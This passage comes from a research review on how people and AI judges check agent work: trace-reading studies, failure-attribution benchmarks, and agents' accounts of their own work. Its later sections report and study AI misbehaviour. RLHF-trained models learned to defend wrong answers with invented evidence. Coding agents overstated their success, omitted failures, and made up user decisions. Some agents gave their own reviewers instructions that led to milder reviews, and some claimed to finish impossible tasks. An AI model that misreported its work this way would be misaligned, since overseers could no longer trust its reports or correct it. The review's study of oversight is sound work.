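The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The researchers picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, and agents have improved since, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents fail today. They are better evidence that a person can miss mistakes even with the whole trace available.

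### A false line and a missing action

The participant with the wrong pizza order had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two. A critique could read, "The log lists three items, but the cart shows two," and anyone could confirm it by looking at the cart. The mistake is about as easy to convey as the faulty slice in the averaging function, but the participant missed it because nothing drew attention to the difference.

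The recipe mistake is different. The heading of the appetizer section was visible in the browser, but in most of the wrong runs the agent never scrolled down to read what was under it. Every line of such a trace can be true, so rereading it would help only someone who wondered what was further down the page.

Once somebody has found the omission, it is easy to explain: "The agent never looked below the appetizer heading, and this recipe is missing." A link to the missing recipe is good evidence. A critic, human or AI, that had only the trace could report that the agent stopped at the heading, but not that a recipe was missing. It would have to visit the site to learn whether the unread part contained any tuna recipes, and if it didn't, the omission did no harm.

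Most of an agent's actions may not be worth reporting, so the share that a report leaves out may be a poor measure of this problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that final reports from 5,115 sessions with coding agents referred to only 9.4% of the agents' actions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. But Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, went through 96 runs of web agents step by step and judged that only about 25% of the steps were needed to trace or verify the answer. The rest were things like loading home pages and abandoned searches.

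Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so the share of actions a report omits is a weak warning sign. This measure also wouldn't reflect the recipe mistake, because the agent never scrolled and the report therefore had no scroll to omit.

People who watch an agent live may be more likely to notice what it skips. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages with manipulative designs, such as defaults that work against the user. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent, mainly because they often stopped it when it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling down to read everything. But they also focused on the agent's path and became more vulnerable to manipulative designs elsewhere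 on the page.

### Mistakes that depend on what the user wanted

The aquarium task produced the most wrong answers, and some of them are hard to define. In six runs the agent made an ordinary mistake: it couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none arrived at the correct answer. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price.

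Suppose annual passes cost the family $250, and day tickets for the whole family cost $70 on weekdays and $90 at weekends. Four weekday visits would cost $280 and four weekend visits $360, so the passes would save $30 or $110. Neither answer is wrong if the user hasn't decided when the family will go.

The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The assumption seems to have depended on how each website was built. The agent consistently assumed that the family were residents on a children's museum website that listed all its prices on one page, and that they weren't on the aquarium's, where residents have to tick a box.

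Participants also changed their minds. Some added dishes after seeing the menu, and some wanted the output in another format. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough". The researchers adjusted their criteria to fit these changes and accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so ten of twelve is a lenient count.

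A critic can't make these adjustments in advance because it lacks information about what the user will settle for. But it can state the condition the answer depends on, such as "This assumes you live outside Washington State." The user can immediately confirm or correct that assumption without judging whether the agent made a mistake.

### Three summaries of the same kind of trace

Participants in the first study found the trace long and repetitive. For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick next to each requirement the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made.

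The 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part before, reviewed finished runs and decided whether each answer was correct. They could still open the full trace.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

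The specification did best, but the comparison is rough. Each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the specification may have had the easier mistakes. Participants could also answer that there was insufficient information, and the researchers decided after the study which tasks this would be a correct answer for. People using the specification took longer and went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some found the list of requirements confusing without an account of what the agent had done. The specification may therefore have done well partly because it led people back to the trace.

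The specification could show that the agent had looked for something and not found it, and this advantage, at least, is probably not due to chance. One participant remarked that in such cases the other two displays gave an impression of confidence that the run didn't justify. An unticked requirement is a simple way to express an omission in words, provided that somebody thought of the requirement.

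### Why a sensible process was persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A reasonable process is a good reason to approve a plan but only weak evidence that the result is correct. A flowchart box labelled "search the recipe site for tuna appetizers" looks the same whether the agent read the whole page or only the top of it. The more a summary focuses on the order of the steps, the less it can show about how well the agent carried them out, which may be why the flowchart did worst. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an earlier study of agents as everyday assistants, likewise found that plausible plans easily led users to misplace their trust.

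Seeing the agent's process helps when its plan lacks a step. One participant saw that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the task required, and correctly rejected the answer. Others felt lost when a display separated the evidence from the order of events. Removing the process from the summary is therefore not clearly an improvement.

Simply seeing evidence also reassured people. One participant who accepted a wrong answer said the display had evidence for every criterion that came to mind, but this check would miss any criterion the participant hadn't thought of. In the third study, participants tended to check the parts where right and wrong were clear, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed mistakes elsewhere. In the aquarium task, the sums could all be correct even if they used a guessed ticket price.

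### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the original interface. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant lines of the trace and the relevant part of a screenshot. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

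| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation (the typical spread of individual values), with a small correction because small samples exaggerate such ratios. For the time taken to catch a wrong answer, the difference is 41 seconds and the pooled standard deviation is about 62 seconds, which gives a ratio of about 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. The effect is written as −0.65 because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5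 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On this scale, the effect on accuracy was 0.18. This small gain came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the original interface but accepted with the new one. The new interface didn't help them catch any more mistakes. The largest effect, 0.85, was on participants' confidence when they accepted a wrong answer.

All of these figures are very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from −1.54 to 0.12 for time, so the new interface may not save any time. For confidence, it runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the increase could be anything from negligible to very large. For accuracy, it runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so a large improvement remains possible. The uncertainty about time and confidence is probably even greater than these intervals suggest,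 because those two calculations treat each answer as independent, although the same person often gave several.

If the rise in confidence is real, it matters more than the average suggests, because it would make mistakes harder to find. With the original interface, participants were 1.4 points less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, so a manager could have caught some of the mistakes by having the low-confidence answers rechecked. With the new interface, participants were about equally confident in both.

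The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent claimed to have met it, even when it hadn't. This turned a false line in a long log into a prominent tick. Agents sometimes overstate their success, and a summary based on their claims will repeat the overstatement in a form that is easier to believe. An automatic version of the interface could also add new mistakes.

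### Other studies of people checking agents

A slightly larger experiment with web agents supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Hwang and Nam built HANSEL, a tool that picks out the web pages on which an agent's answer depends and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches restored. The user can then explore the live page instead of reading about it. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary list of source links, and corrected them where necessary. Both versions included the trace.

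Participants who got the answer right took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it. Their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Participants submitted the correct answer in 82.1% of cases with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Zhang, Hwang and Nam saw some participants check only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

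*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each had a coding agent write six short Python functions. Two of the six contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and the instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects with a usable result. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed, and were hardly more confident about the ones they fixed. The time they spent was a much better guide to whether they had fixed a defect, at 10.8 minutes for those they fixed and 5.8 minutes for those they missed.

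The researchers also traced where the checking failed. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this error, but testing an approved charge of $50 with a refund of $50 would, because the program would return 50 instead of 0.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the automatic checks. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more by other routes. The largest drop, from 65 cases to 40, came from checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases, participants had this evidence on the screen but didn't realise what it meant. A failing example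 may need a sentence stating what the result should have been.

Like the Magentic-UI studies, these results show that people can check actively, feel sure and still miss the mistake. The study didn't test whether a better display would help. The figure of 28 in 71 also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest one. Participants improved from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but telling overseers what they have missed seems worth trying.

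The largest of these experiments, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had 48 participants supervise agents as they worked, and compared four ways of dividing the work between person and agent. The choice of strategy affected how often people faced a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they corrected one they could see. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong gain in corrections. A plan may prevent some mistakes and still make the remaining ones harder to suspect, so this result is compatible with the finding that sensible plans can mislead.

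Written reasoning can mislead people even when there are no actions to check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) paid participants for judging AI answers correctly, with 25 people in each condition. Those who saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards accepted more wrong answers.

People probably check less carefully in everyday work than in a laboratory, where a researcher is often watching and participants expect mistakes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct. Those developers would miss the silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or stopped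 reading it because it was too long or took too much attention.

It is not yet known whether a trace helps people review code written by agents. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes an experiment in which reviewers see the code change alone, with the raw trace, or with selected evidence from the trace. The experiment would mainly measure how often reviewers approve an incorrect change, but also whether their confidence matches the correctness of their decisions.

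## Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Failure attribution is the task of working out which step caused an agent's run to fail. A judge, usually a model, reads the record of the failed run and names the step responsible, and often the kind of mistake too. Unlike the people who checked web agents' traces, this judge normally knows that the run failed.

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lyon. (This trace is invented.)

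| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 2 | Reads on the conference website that the event opens on 03/07, and notes "7 March" |
| 5 | Misspells a station name, gets no results, and corrects the spelling in step 6 |
| 9 | Books a non-refundable hotel room for 7 March |
| 12 | Enters 7 March on the registration form, which rejects the date |
| 13 | Reports that the registration form is broken |

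An agent using a French website reads 03/07 as 7 March instead of 3 July in step 2. The error doesn't surface until step 12, and the steps in between look sensible to anyone who believes the date. A critic that blamed step 12 would lead a developer to try to fix a form that works. A better critique would be: "Step 2 reads 03/07 as 7 March, but the site is French, so it means 3 July."

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common test for the cause of a failure. An error is decisive if correcting that step would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the earlier steps stay as they were and the later ones go well. In the Lyon trace, steps 2 and 9 both qualify, because booking a room for July in step 9 could still have saved the trip. Step 12 doesn't, because by then the user has paid for a room in March. The judge should name the earliest decisive error, which is step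 2.

The misspelling in step 5 is also an error, but a harmless one. Annotators working with Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, and only 50 were the labelled causes. Of the rest, agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% went uncorrected but did no harm. A critic that reports every error will therefore give the overseer a list of mostly unimportant ones. To report only the cause, it has to work out what became of each error.

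### Listing every error

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on the first of these tasks, listing every error. Most of its 148 traces come from a team of agents answering research questions, and the rest come from a single agent fixing issues from SWE-bench. To provoke errors, the researchers gave the coding agent extra restrictions, such as a limit on how much it could print.

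Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through each model call and tool call. They recorded each error's location, category, evidence and impact, along with a description. This took 30 to 40 minutes per trace, and four rounds of checking by machine-learning researchers added about 80 minutes. The final count was 841 errors, 42% of which were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. In a review of 63 traces, the checkers changed the labels on 5% to 6% of steps. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as high agreement, but people may accept an existing label that they would not have chosen themselves.

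The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did poorly, especially on the longer coding traces. Three of the eight models produced no results on the coding traces, which were too long for them. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, got much better results by having GPT-5.4 judge each step separately and then assess the run as a whole. Each cell in the table gives the figure for research traces first, then the figure for coding traces.

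| Judge | Location correct | Category (F1) | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once | 54.6%, 23.8% | 0.39, 0.15 | 18.3%, 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | 29.2%, 7.0% | 0.43, 0.50 | 14.6%, 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step and overall | 82.3%, 86.0% | 0.55, 0.70 | 61.6%, 63.8% |

GPT-5.4 could often identify the kinds of error in a long trace without being able to locate them. An overseer who learns only that a trace of several hundred thousand words contains "a formatting error" can't easily confirm it. The same model did far better when it read step by step, so the difficulty seems to lie largely in how a judge reads the trace. Madvil and colleagues define the location and joint scores as shares of the errors that a judge reports, so the scores resemble precision and don't measure how many errors the judge missed.

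Some categories were much harder than others for the 2025 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.70 for departures from the goal and 0.67 for misread tool output. Nearly every model scored zero for context handling failures, in which an agent loses track of earlier information or instructions. To notice such a failure, a judge has to compare a step with something much earlier. The step-by-step method raised the score for this category to 0.58, although some categories have so few examples that their scores are rough.

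Judging the whole run and judging single steps also exposed different errors. In one trace, an agent had to find two measurements in a YouTube video and made them up. Both methods showed this, but judging single steps also revealed a malformed command, while judging the whole run revealed a poor search and repeated failed attempts.

Many of the errors in *TRAIL* did little damage. Madvil and colleagues found 44 traces that the annotators had rated at least 3.5 out of 5 overall despite labelled errors. One had a perfect rating, and its only labelled error was a missing tag at the end of a plan.

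### Naming the decisive step

Who&When is a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which the task is to find the step that caused the failure. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 126 of these runs, which have about nine steps on average. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 45.2% of them, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so they may not have seen all the evidence.

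The other 58 runs average 52 steps and are harder. Qi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 named the exact step in 46.8% of the shorter runs and 27.6% of the longer ones. On coding runs that averaged 120 steps, the best result was 24.4%, from their own method, which requires a quotation for every suspected error and then checks whether the agent later fixed the error.

These scores may understate how useful the answers are. A judge that named step 3 of the Lyon trace would get no credit, but an overseer who started reading there would soon find the wrong date.

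Here too, planted errors gave much higher scores than real ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by their wording. It found 90.9% of the faults planted in one large collection of runs, but only 27.1% of the decisive steps in 218 natural failures. Planting probably explains only part of the gap, because the natural runs were also longer (about 27 steps each instead of six) and the program had far fewer of them to learn from.

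### Before, during and after a run

Some problems are visible before an agent starts. Zhao and colleagues compared what automatic methods could detect from an agent's setup, from the beginning of a run, and from the complete record. They asked a different question and used a different measure at each stage, so the results don't show at which stage problems are easiest to detect.

| Stage | Question | Best or typical result | Simple comparison |
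|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Does the agent have tools or permissions it doesn't need? | F1 of 0.695 | 0.601 (flag everything) |
| During (first quarter) | Will this coding run fail? | AUC of 0.742 | 0.5 (guessing) |
| After | Did this coding run fail? | AUC of about 0.83 | 0.5 (guessing) |
| After | Which step was decisive? | 45.2% correct | 11.9% (guessing) |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one.

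Excess permissions are easy to put into words. A critic could write, "This agent only has to read invoices, but it can also delete them," and the overseer could confirm it from the task and the list of tools. But models were only slightly better at finding excess permissions than a rule that flagged everything. Zhao and colleagues also found a flaw in their own test. In one of its six sources, the necessary tool always came first, so a rule that flagged all the others got a perfect score without reading anything.

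The early warnings are weaker than their scores suggest. On coding runs, a method that used only length reached an AUC of 0.794 after the first quarter, because failed runs tended to be shorter. But the length of the first quarter reveals the length of the whole run, which nobody knows while an agent is still working. On customer-service runs, no method reached an AUC of 0.70 even with the complete record. These methods also calculate a risk score from features such as length and the links between steps, so overseers get a warning without an explanation they can check.

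In another test, Zhao and colleagues planted faults that made an agent rely on an outdated version of a file, and measured how many the methods caught as they happened. With false alarms limited to 5%, the methods caught between 6% and 12% of the faults. The researchers don't treat this result as evidence about real faults, because planting the faults left traces that a simple rule could detect.

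### Mistakes that the record hides

A judge can be wrong about whether a run failed even with a complete record of it. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 931 runs by agents that operate phones. When five judging methods used GPT-5-mini, 48 runs were misjudged by at least four of them. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the number was 78.

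| Why the judges were wrong | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rejected a success** | | | |
| Relied on the last screenshot | The agent created a folder and then left that screen | 12 | 1 |
| Didn't recognise success | The task was to start a chat, but judges expected a sent message | 9 | 4 |
| The change was never visible | The agent queued songs without opening the queue | 7 | 1 |
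| No final confirmation | No screenshot showed that the account had become private | 2 | 1 |
| **Accepted a failure** | | | |
| Missed a condition | The agent opened a car park, but not the nearest | 5 | 27 |
| Accepted part of the task | The agent typed a note but didn't save it | 5 | 27 |
| The screen looked right | The agent listed flights but never identified the cheapest | 8 | 17 |

A short critique would help with several of these. For example, an overseer can use the record to confirm the critique "The task was to find the nearest car park, and the agent never compared distances." But the record doesn't show the song queue, just as it doesn't show the unread recipe section, so somebody has to open the queue to check.

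Mistakes in judging a run depend on the judge as well as the record. GPT-5-mini's mistakes were mostly rejections of successful runs, while Qwen's were mostly acceptances of failed ones, and only 22 runs were misjudged by both. Showing a simple judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Both models in the table are now old, so the counts are weak evidence of how often current judges make these mistakes.

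### Where annotators disagree

Disagreement among experts limits how often a judge can match the expert label. Qi and colleagues had three people annotate each run, and at least two chose the same step in 98.2% of customer-service runs and 91.9% of coding runs. Human disagreement therefore doesn't explain why the best method found only 24.4% of the decisive steps in the coding runs.

People seem to agree less about what kind of mistake an agent made than about the step where it went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently studied 536 failed runs by teams of agents. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of runs, but their agreement on the main category of mistake was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.62. A fourth annotator then reviewed each run, and the final set of categories differed from the first three annotators' combined labels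 in 21% of cases. In one disputed run, a route planner returned nothing, but the agents stated a travel distance as if it had come from the planner. One annotator could reasonably call this an invented fact and another an ignored tool failure.

The categories can cause disagreement. In *TRAIL*, "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance" have nearly the same definition, and annotators gave both labels to an agent that skipped a planned search. For the same malformed command, they sometimes blamed the model that wrote it and sometimes the tool that received it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) found in *AgentAtlas* that, on synthetic traces, models' agreement with the labels could change substantially when the list of categories was removed.

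Some labels are wrong. One annotator in *TRAIL* said an agent had repeated a web search with empty text. Madvil and colleagues checked the trace and found two different searches. The agent had shortened the second because the first was too specific.

A run can also have more than one reasonable answer. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *ReplayRCA* that a label identifies only one step, even if correcting a different step would also have saved the run, as with steps 2 and 9 of the Lyon trace. Agents can also recover from a faulty step. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes search agents that later found the right document, so the faulty step no longer explained the outcome.

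### Rerunning an agent with a diagnosis

Researchers can test a diagnosis by giving it to the agent and seeing whether the agent succeeds, instead of comparing the diagnosis with a label. As with program repair, they also need to know how often the agent would succeed if it tried again without the diagnosis.

Luan and colleagues found that restarting from scratch up to three times repaired 6.9% of 536 failed agent runs. Having the agent first reflect on its failed answer, or having a separate critic review it, did no better. The critic saw only the final output, which may not show where the run went wrong. The researchers then replayed each run up to a suspicious step and told the agent what was wrong there, for example by naming the condition it had violated and asking for an action that complied. A single attempt repaired 20.2% of the failures. Part of the gain may come from restarting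 at the right step rather than from the explanation.

Qi and colleagues gave an agent written diagnoses before it retried tasks it had failed. With diagnoses from their method, it solved about 55% of the airline tasks, 72% of the retail tasks and 32% of the coding tasks. Diagnoses produced by simply asking for the decisive step worked nearly as well, at 45%, 61% and 29%. The comparison did not include a second attempt without a diagnosis, so some of these successes may be due to luck.

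A second experiment by the same researchers avoids this problem. They collected diagnoses from a third of the tasks and gave them to the agent before it attempted the rest. The agent attempted all the remaining tasks, including ones it had solved before, so luck could lower its score as well as raise it. Its average success rate on them rose by 5.7 percentage points, or about ten tasks. The gain is small, but it suggests that a written diagnosis can contain a lesson that applies beyond one run.

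How much a diagnosis helps also depends on the kind of error. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) studied systems that search for documents and then answer a question. Formatting and reasoning errors were easier to repair than search errors, because the system already had the evidence it needed and didn't have to find a missing document. Correct diagnoses led to more repairs than incorrect ones, but some repairs succeeded despite a wrong diagnosis.

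An agent can also fail after receiving a correct diagnosis. *Fine-MFA* (2026) describes an agent that had to move a plum but had chosen a plate. After receiving the correct diagnosis, it moved the plate again. Another agent had kept looking for a can in the wrong place. After being told this, it found the can on another table but put it in a drawer instead of on the counter. The second diagnosis fixed the original error, but a test that recorded only the final outcome would miss that. *CUADebug* (2026) counts such cases separately by checking whether the original error is gone and whether a new one has appeared.

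Canale and Soulis tested whether models could repair an agent's failed run without explaining anything. The agents worked in a simulated back office, where they could fail by overlooking one fact, such as a memo that changed delivery dates during a strike. A model acting as judge read the record of a failed run and chose one step and a replacement action. The researchers restored the exact state before that step, carried out the new action and let the agent continue five times. They did the same with the agent's original action, then subtracted its success rate from that of the new action. If the agent succeeded four times out of five with the new action and once with the old one, the judge would score 80 − 20 = 60 points.

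On 62 failures, the best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points. Every model was unable to repair the same five failures, and none of the differences between models was statistically clear. When the researchers forced a strong model to change only the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so the useful place to intervene was often an earlier step. The judge couldn't send the agent any message, so the repairs didn't depend on the agent understanding an explanation.

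A model that is good at diagnosing failures afterwards can be bad at preventing them. In a second test, the judge watched a run unfold and could replace one action before the agent did something irreversible, such as issuing a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing finished runs but the worst of five at this live task, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. The live task is harder, partly because the judge doesn't know whether the run will fail. In the Lyon trace, a judge who sees the rejected form has a reason to go back and check the date. Before the agent books the hotel, the only sign of trouble is the note "7 March" next to a French website that says 03/07.

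## AI systems' accounts of their own work

When an agent finishes a task, its user often reads the agent's own report first. The agent took every step itself, so it should be able to list what it skipped or failed to do. But if training rewarded it for work that looked finished, it may have learned to leave those things out.

### Rewarding explanations that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The models answered questions about long passages and solved programming problems. People then had a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

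Training led people to approve more of the models' answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. People also accepted wrong answers more often. Without being asked to, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train for the opposite effect in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. The researchers repeated this for several rounds, retraining the verifier on the new solutions each time.

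Over the rounds, people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder for people to check, and the game reversed this with some loss of accuracy. So optimising an explanation can help or mislead an overseer, depending on what earns the reward. But the game needs an answer key to determine whether a convincing solution deserves the helpful prover's reward or the sneaky one's.

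### Overstated success

These experiments used short tasks and models that are now old. More recent evidence comes from coding agents, which often work for hours before a person looks at the result. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes many cases of AIs overstating their success. The cases come from personal experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on large tasks that software can't easily check. Greenblatt expects such problems to be rarer in ordinary programming. The table shows four of the cases.

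| Task | What the agent reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Set up new machines with an existing script | It had finished | The script had printed errors showing that it failed |
| Build a set of questions that each take several steps to answer | A neatly formatted sample | The questions gave away the result of an intermediate step |
| Rewrite a program so that users can interrupt it at various points | An "additive approach" that kept the old functions | The program still used the old functions, and nothing could interrupt it |
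| Merge several attempts at raising a score | How the attempts differed | One attempt had got its score by cheating |

Each omission can be described in a sentence that the user could easily confirm. In the third case, the existing tests passed despite the omission because they used the old functions, which the agent hadn't changed. The user would have learned more from the sentence "The program still calls the old functions" than from the test results.

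In all four cases, the model acknowledged the problem when Greenblatt asked a direct enough question. When Greenblatt asked how the rewritten program worked, the agent still didn't mention the gap, but when asked whether it had actually done the rewrite, it said it hadn't. Asking takes little effort, so it seems worth doing every time, but it can also produce false alarms. A model that Greenblatt asked to look for issues once took this as a hint that there was one, and kept asking where the issue was.

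Greenblatt also had separate models review the agents' work. On fairly simple tasks, the reviewers gave a reasonable picture if they were told to be critical and to ignore existing descriptions of the work. On harder tasks, reviewers sometimes believed the agents' write-ups and concluded that a failed task had succeeded, occasionally even when they had been looking for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews. An overseer who relies on a second model should therefore write that model's instructions personally and have it examine the work before it reads the report.

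Greenblatt had not seen the models tell direct, clearly intentional lies, and suspects that they learned these habits in training because graders rewarded apparent success. This is a guess, and some of the failures could be plain incompetence. In April, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that this behaviour would become much less of a problem within a year, on tasks about as hard for the models available then as the current tasks are for current models. OpenAI's newest models don't fit that forecast so far. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. That comparison doesn't measure how often they do it, and the forecast period doesn't end for several months.

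### Comparing reports with transcripts

For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the Docent team at the AI research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 transcripts to find out how often coding agents overstate their success. Some transcripts came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts using a written procedure.

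The judge collected the agent's statements about what it had done, what worked and what it had verified, then searched the transcript for the evidence behind each one. A statement counted as overselling if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent claimed to have verified something it had never checked. For example, "All tests pass" counted if a test had failed or if the agent had never run the tests. It didn't count if the agent admitted the specific gap in the same message.

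| Source | Sessions judged | Overselling, not severe | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 32.9% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | 3,627 | 5.6% | 0.1% |

In one severe case, an agent had to ask its user planning questions, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned 16 empty replies. After each one, the agent made up a choice and attributed it to the user. It saved these choices in a file that later agents would treat as settled, then summarized them as the user's decisions. The user, who had seen no questions, asked where the answers had come from.

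A milder case concerned a missing link on a web page. The agent found that the code for the link had never gone live, and pushed it so that the hosting platform would publish it. It then listed the link under "Verified working", although the page required a login and the agent had never seen the page. The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, and the user could check in seconds. The Docent team considered this a borderline case of overselling.

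A critique can convey both mistakes by quoting parts of the transcript, such as the empty replies or the redirect to the login page. This makes them among the easiest mistakes in agentic work to explain. Overseers miss them mainly when they read the report instead of the transcript.

The 1.8% is probably more reliable than the 34.7% total for SWE-chat, because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, challenged each severe verdict but not the milder ones. It began each challenge by making the best case that the agent had done nothing wrong, and the Docent team reviewed disagreements between the models while refining the procedure. The definition also counts false statements about side issues and ones the agent later corrected, so the 34.7% does not mean that agents misled a third of users about whether the main task had succeeded.

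It is unclear why the rate was six times higher in SWE-chat. The two groups of sessions probably differed in tasks, users and models, and the Docent team warns that similar differences make even its comparisons between models unreliable.

Omissions were harder to count than false statements. An agent might announce that a change is ready to merge without mentioning that it never started the required reviews. To notice this, a judge has to check the whole transcript for any sign of the reviews. The Docent team decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons. People reading web agents' traces also had trouble noticing actions the agents never took.

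Evaluators can also confirm that a report is false by setting an impossible task, since any claim of success must be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI test of this kind, in which GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of attempts. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, where most tasks are possible.

### Rewarding an honest confession

If training rewards agents for appearing to succeed, one remedy is to reward them for admitting failure as well. In its work on confessions, first published in December 2025, OpenAI trains a model to answer and then report its own failures. The model is rewarded for the honesty of this confession separately from its answer.

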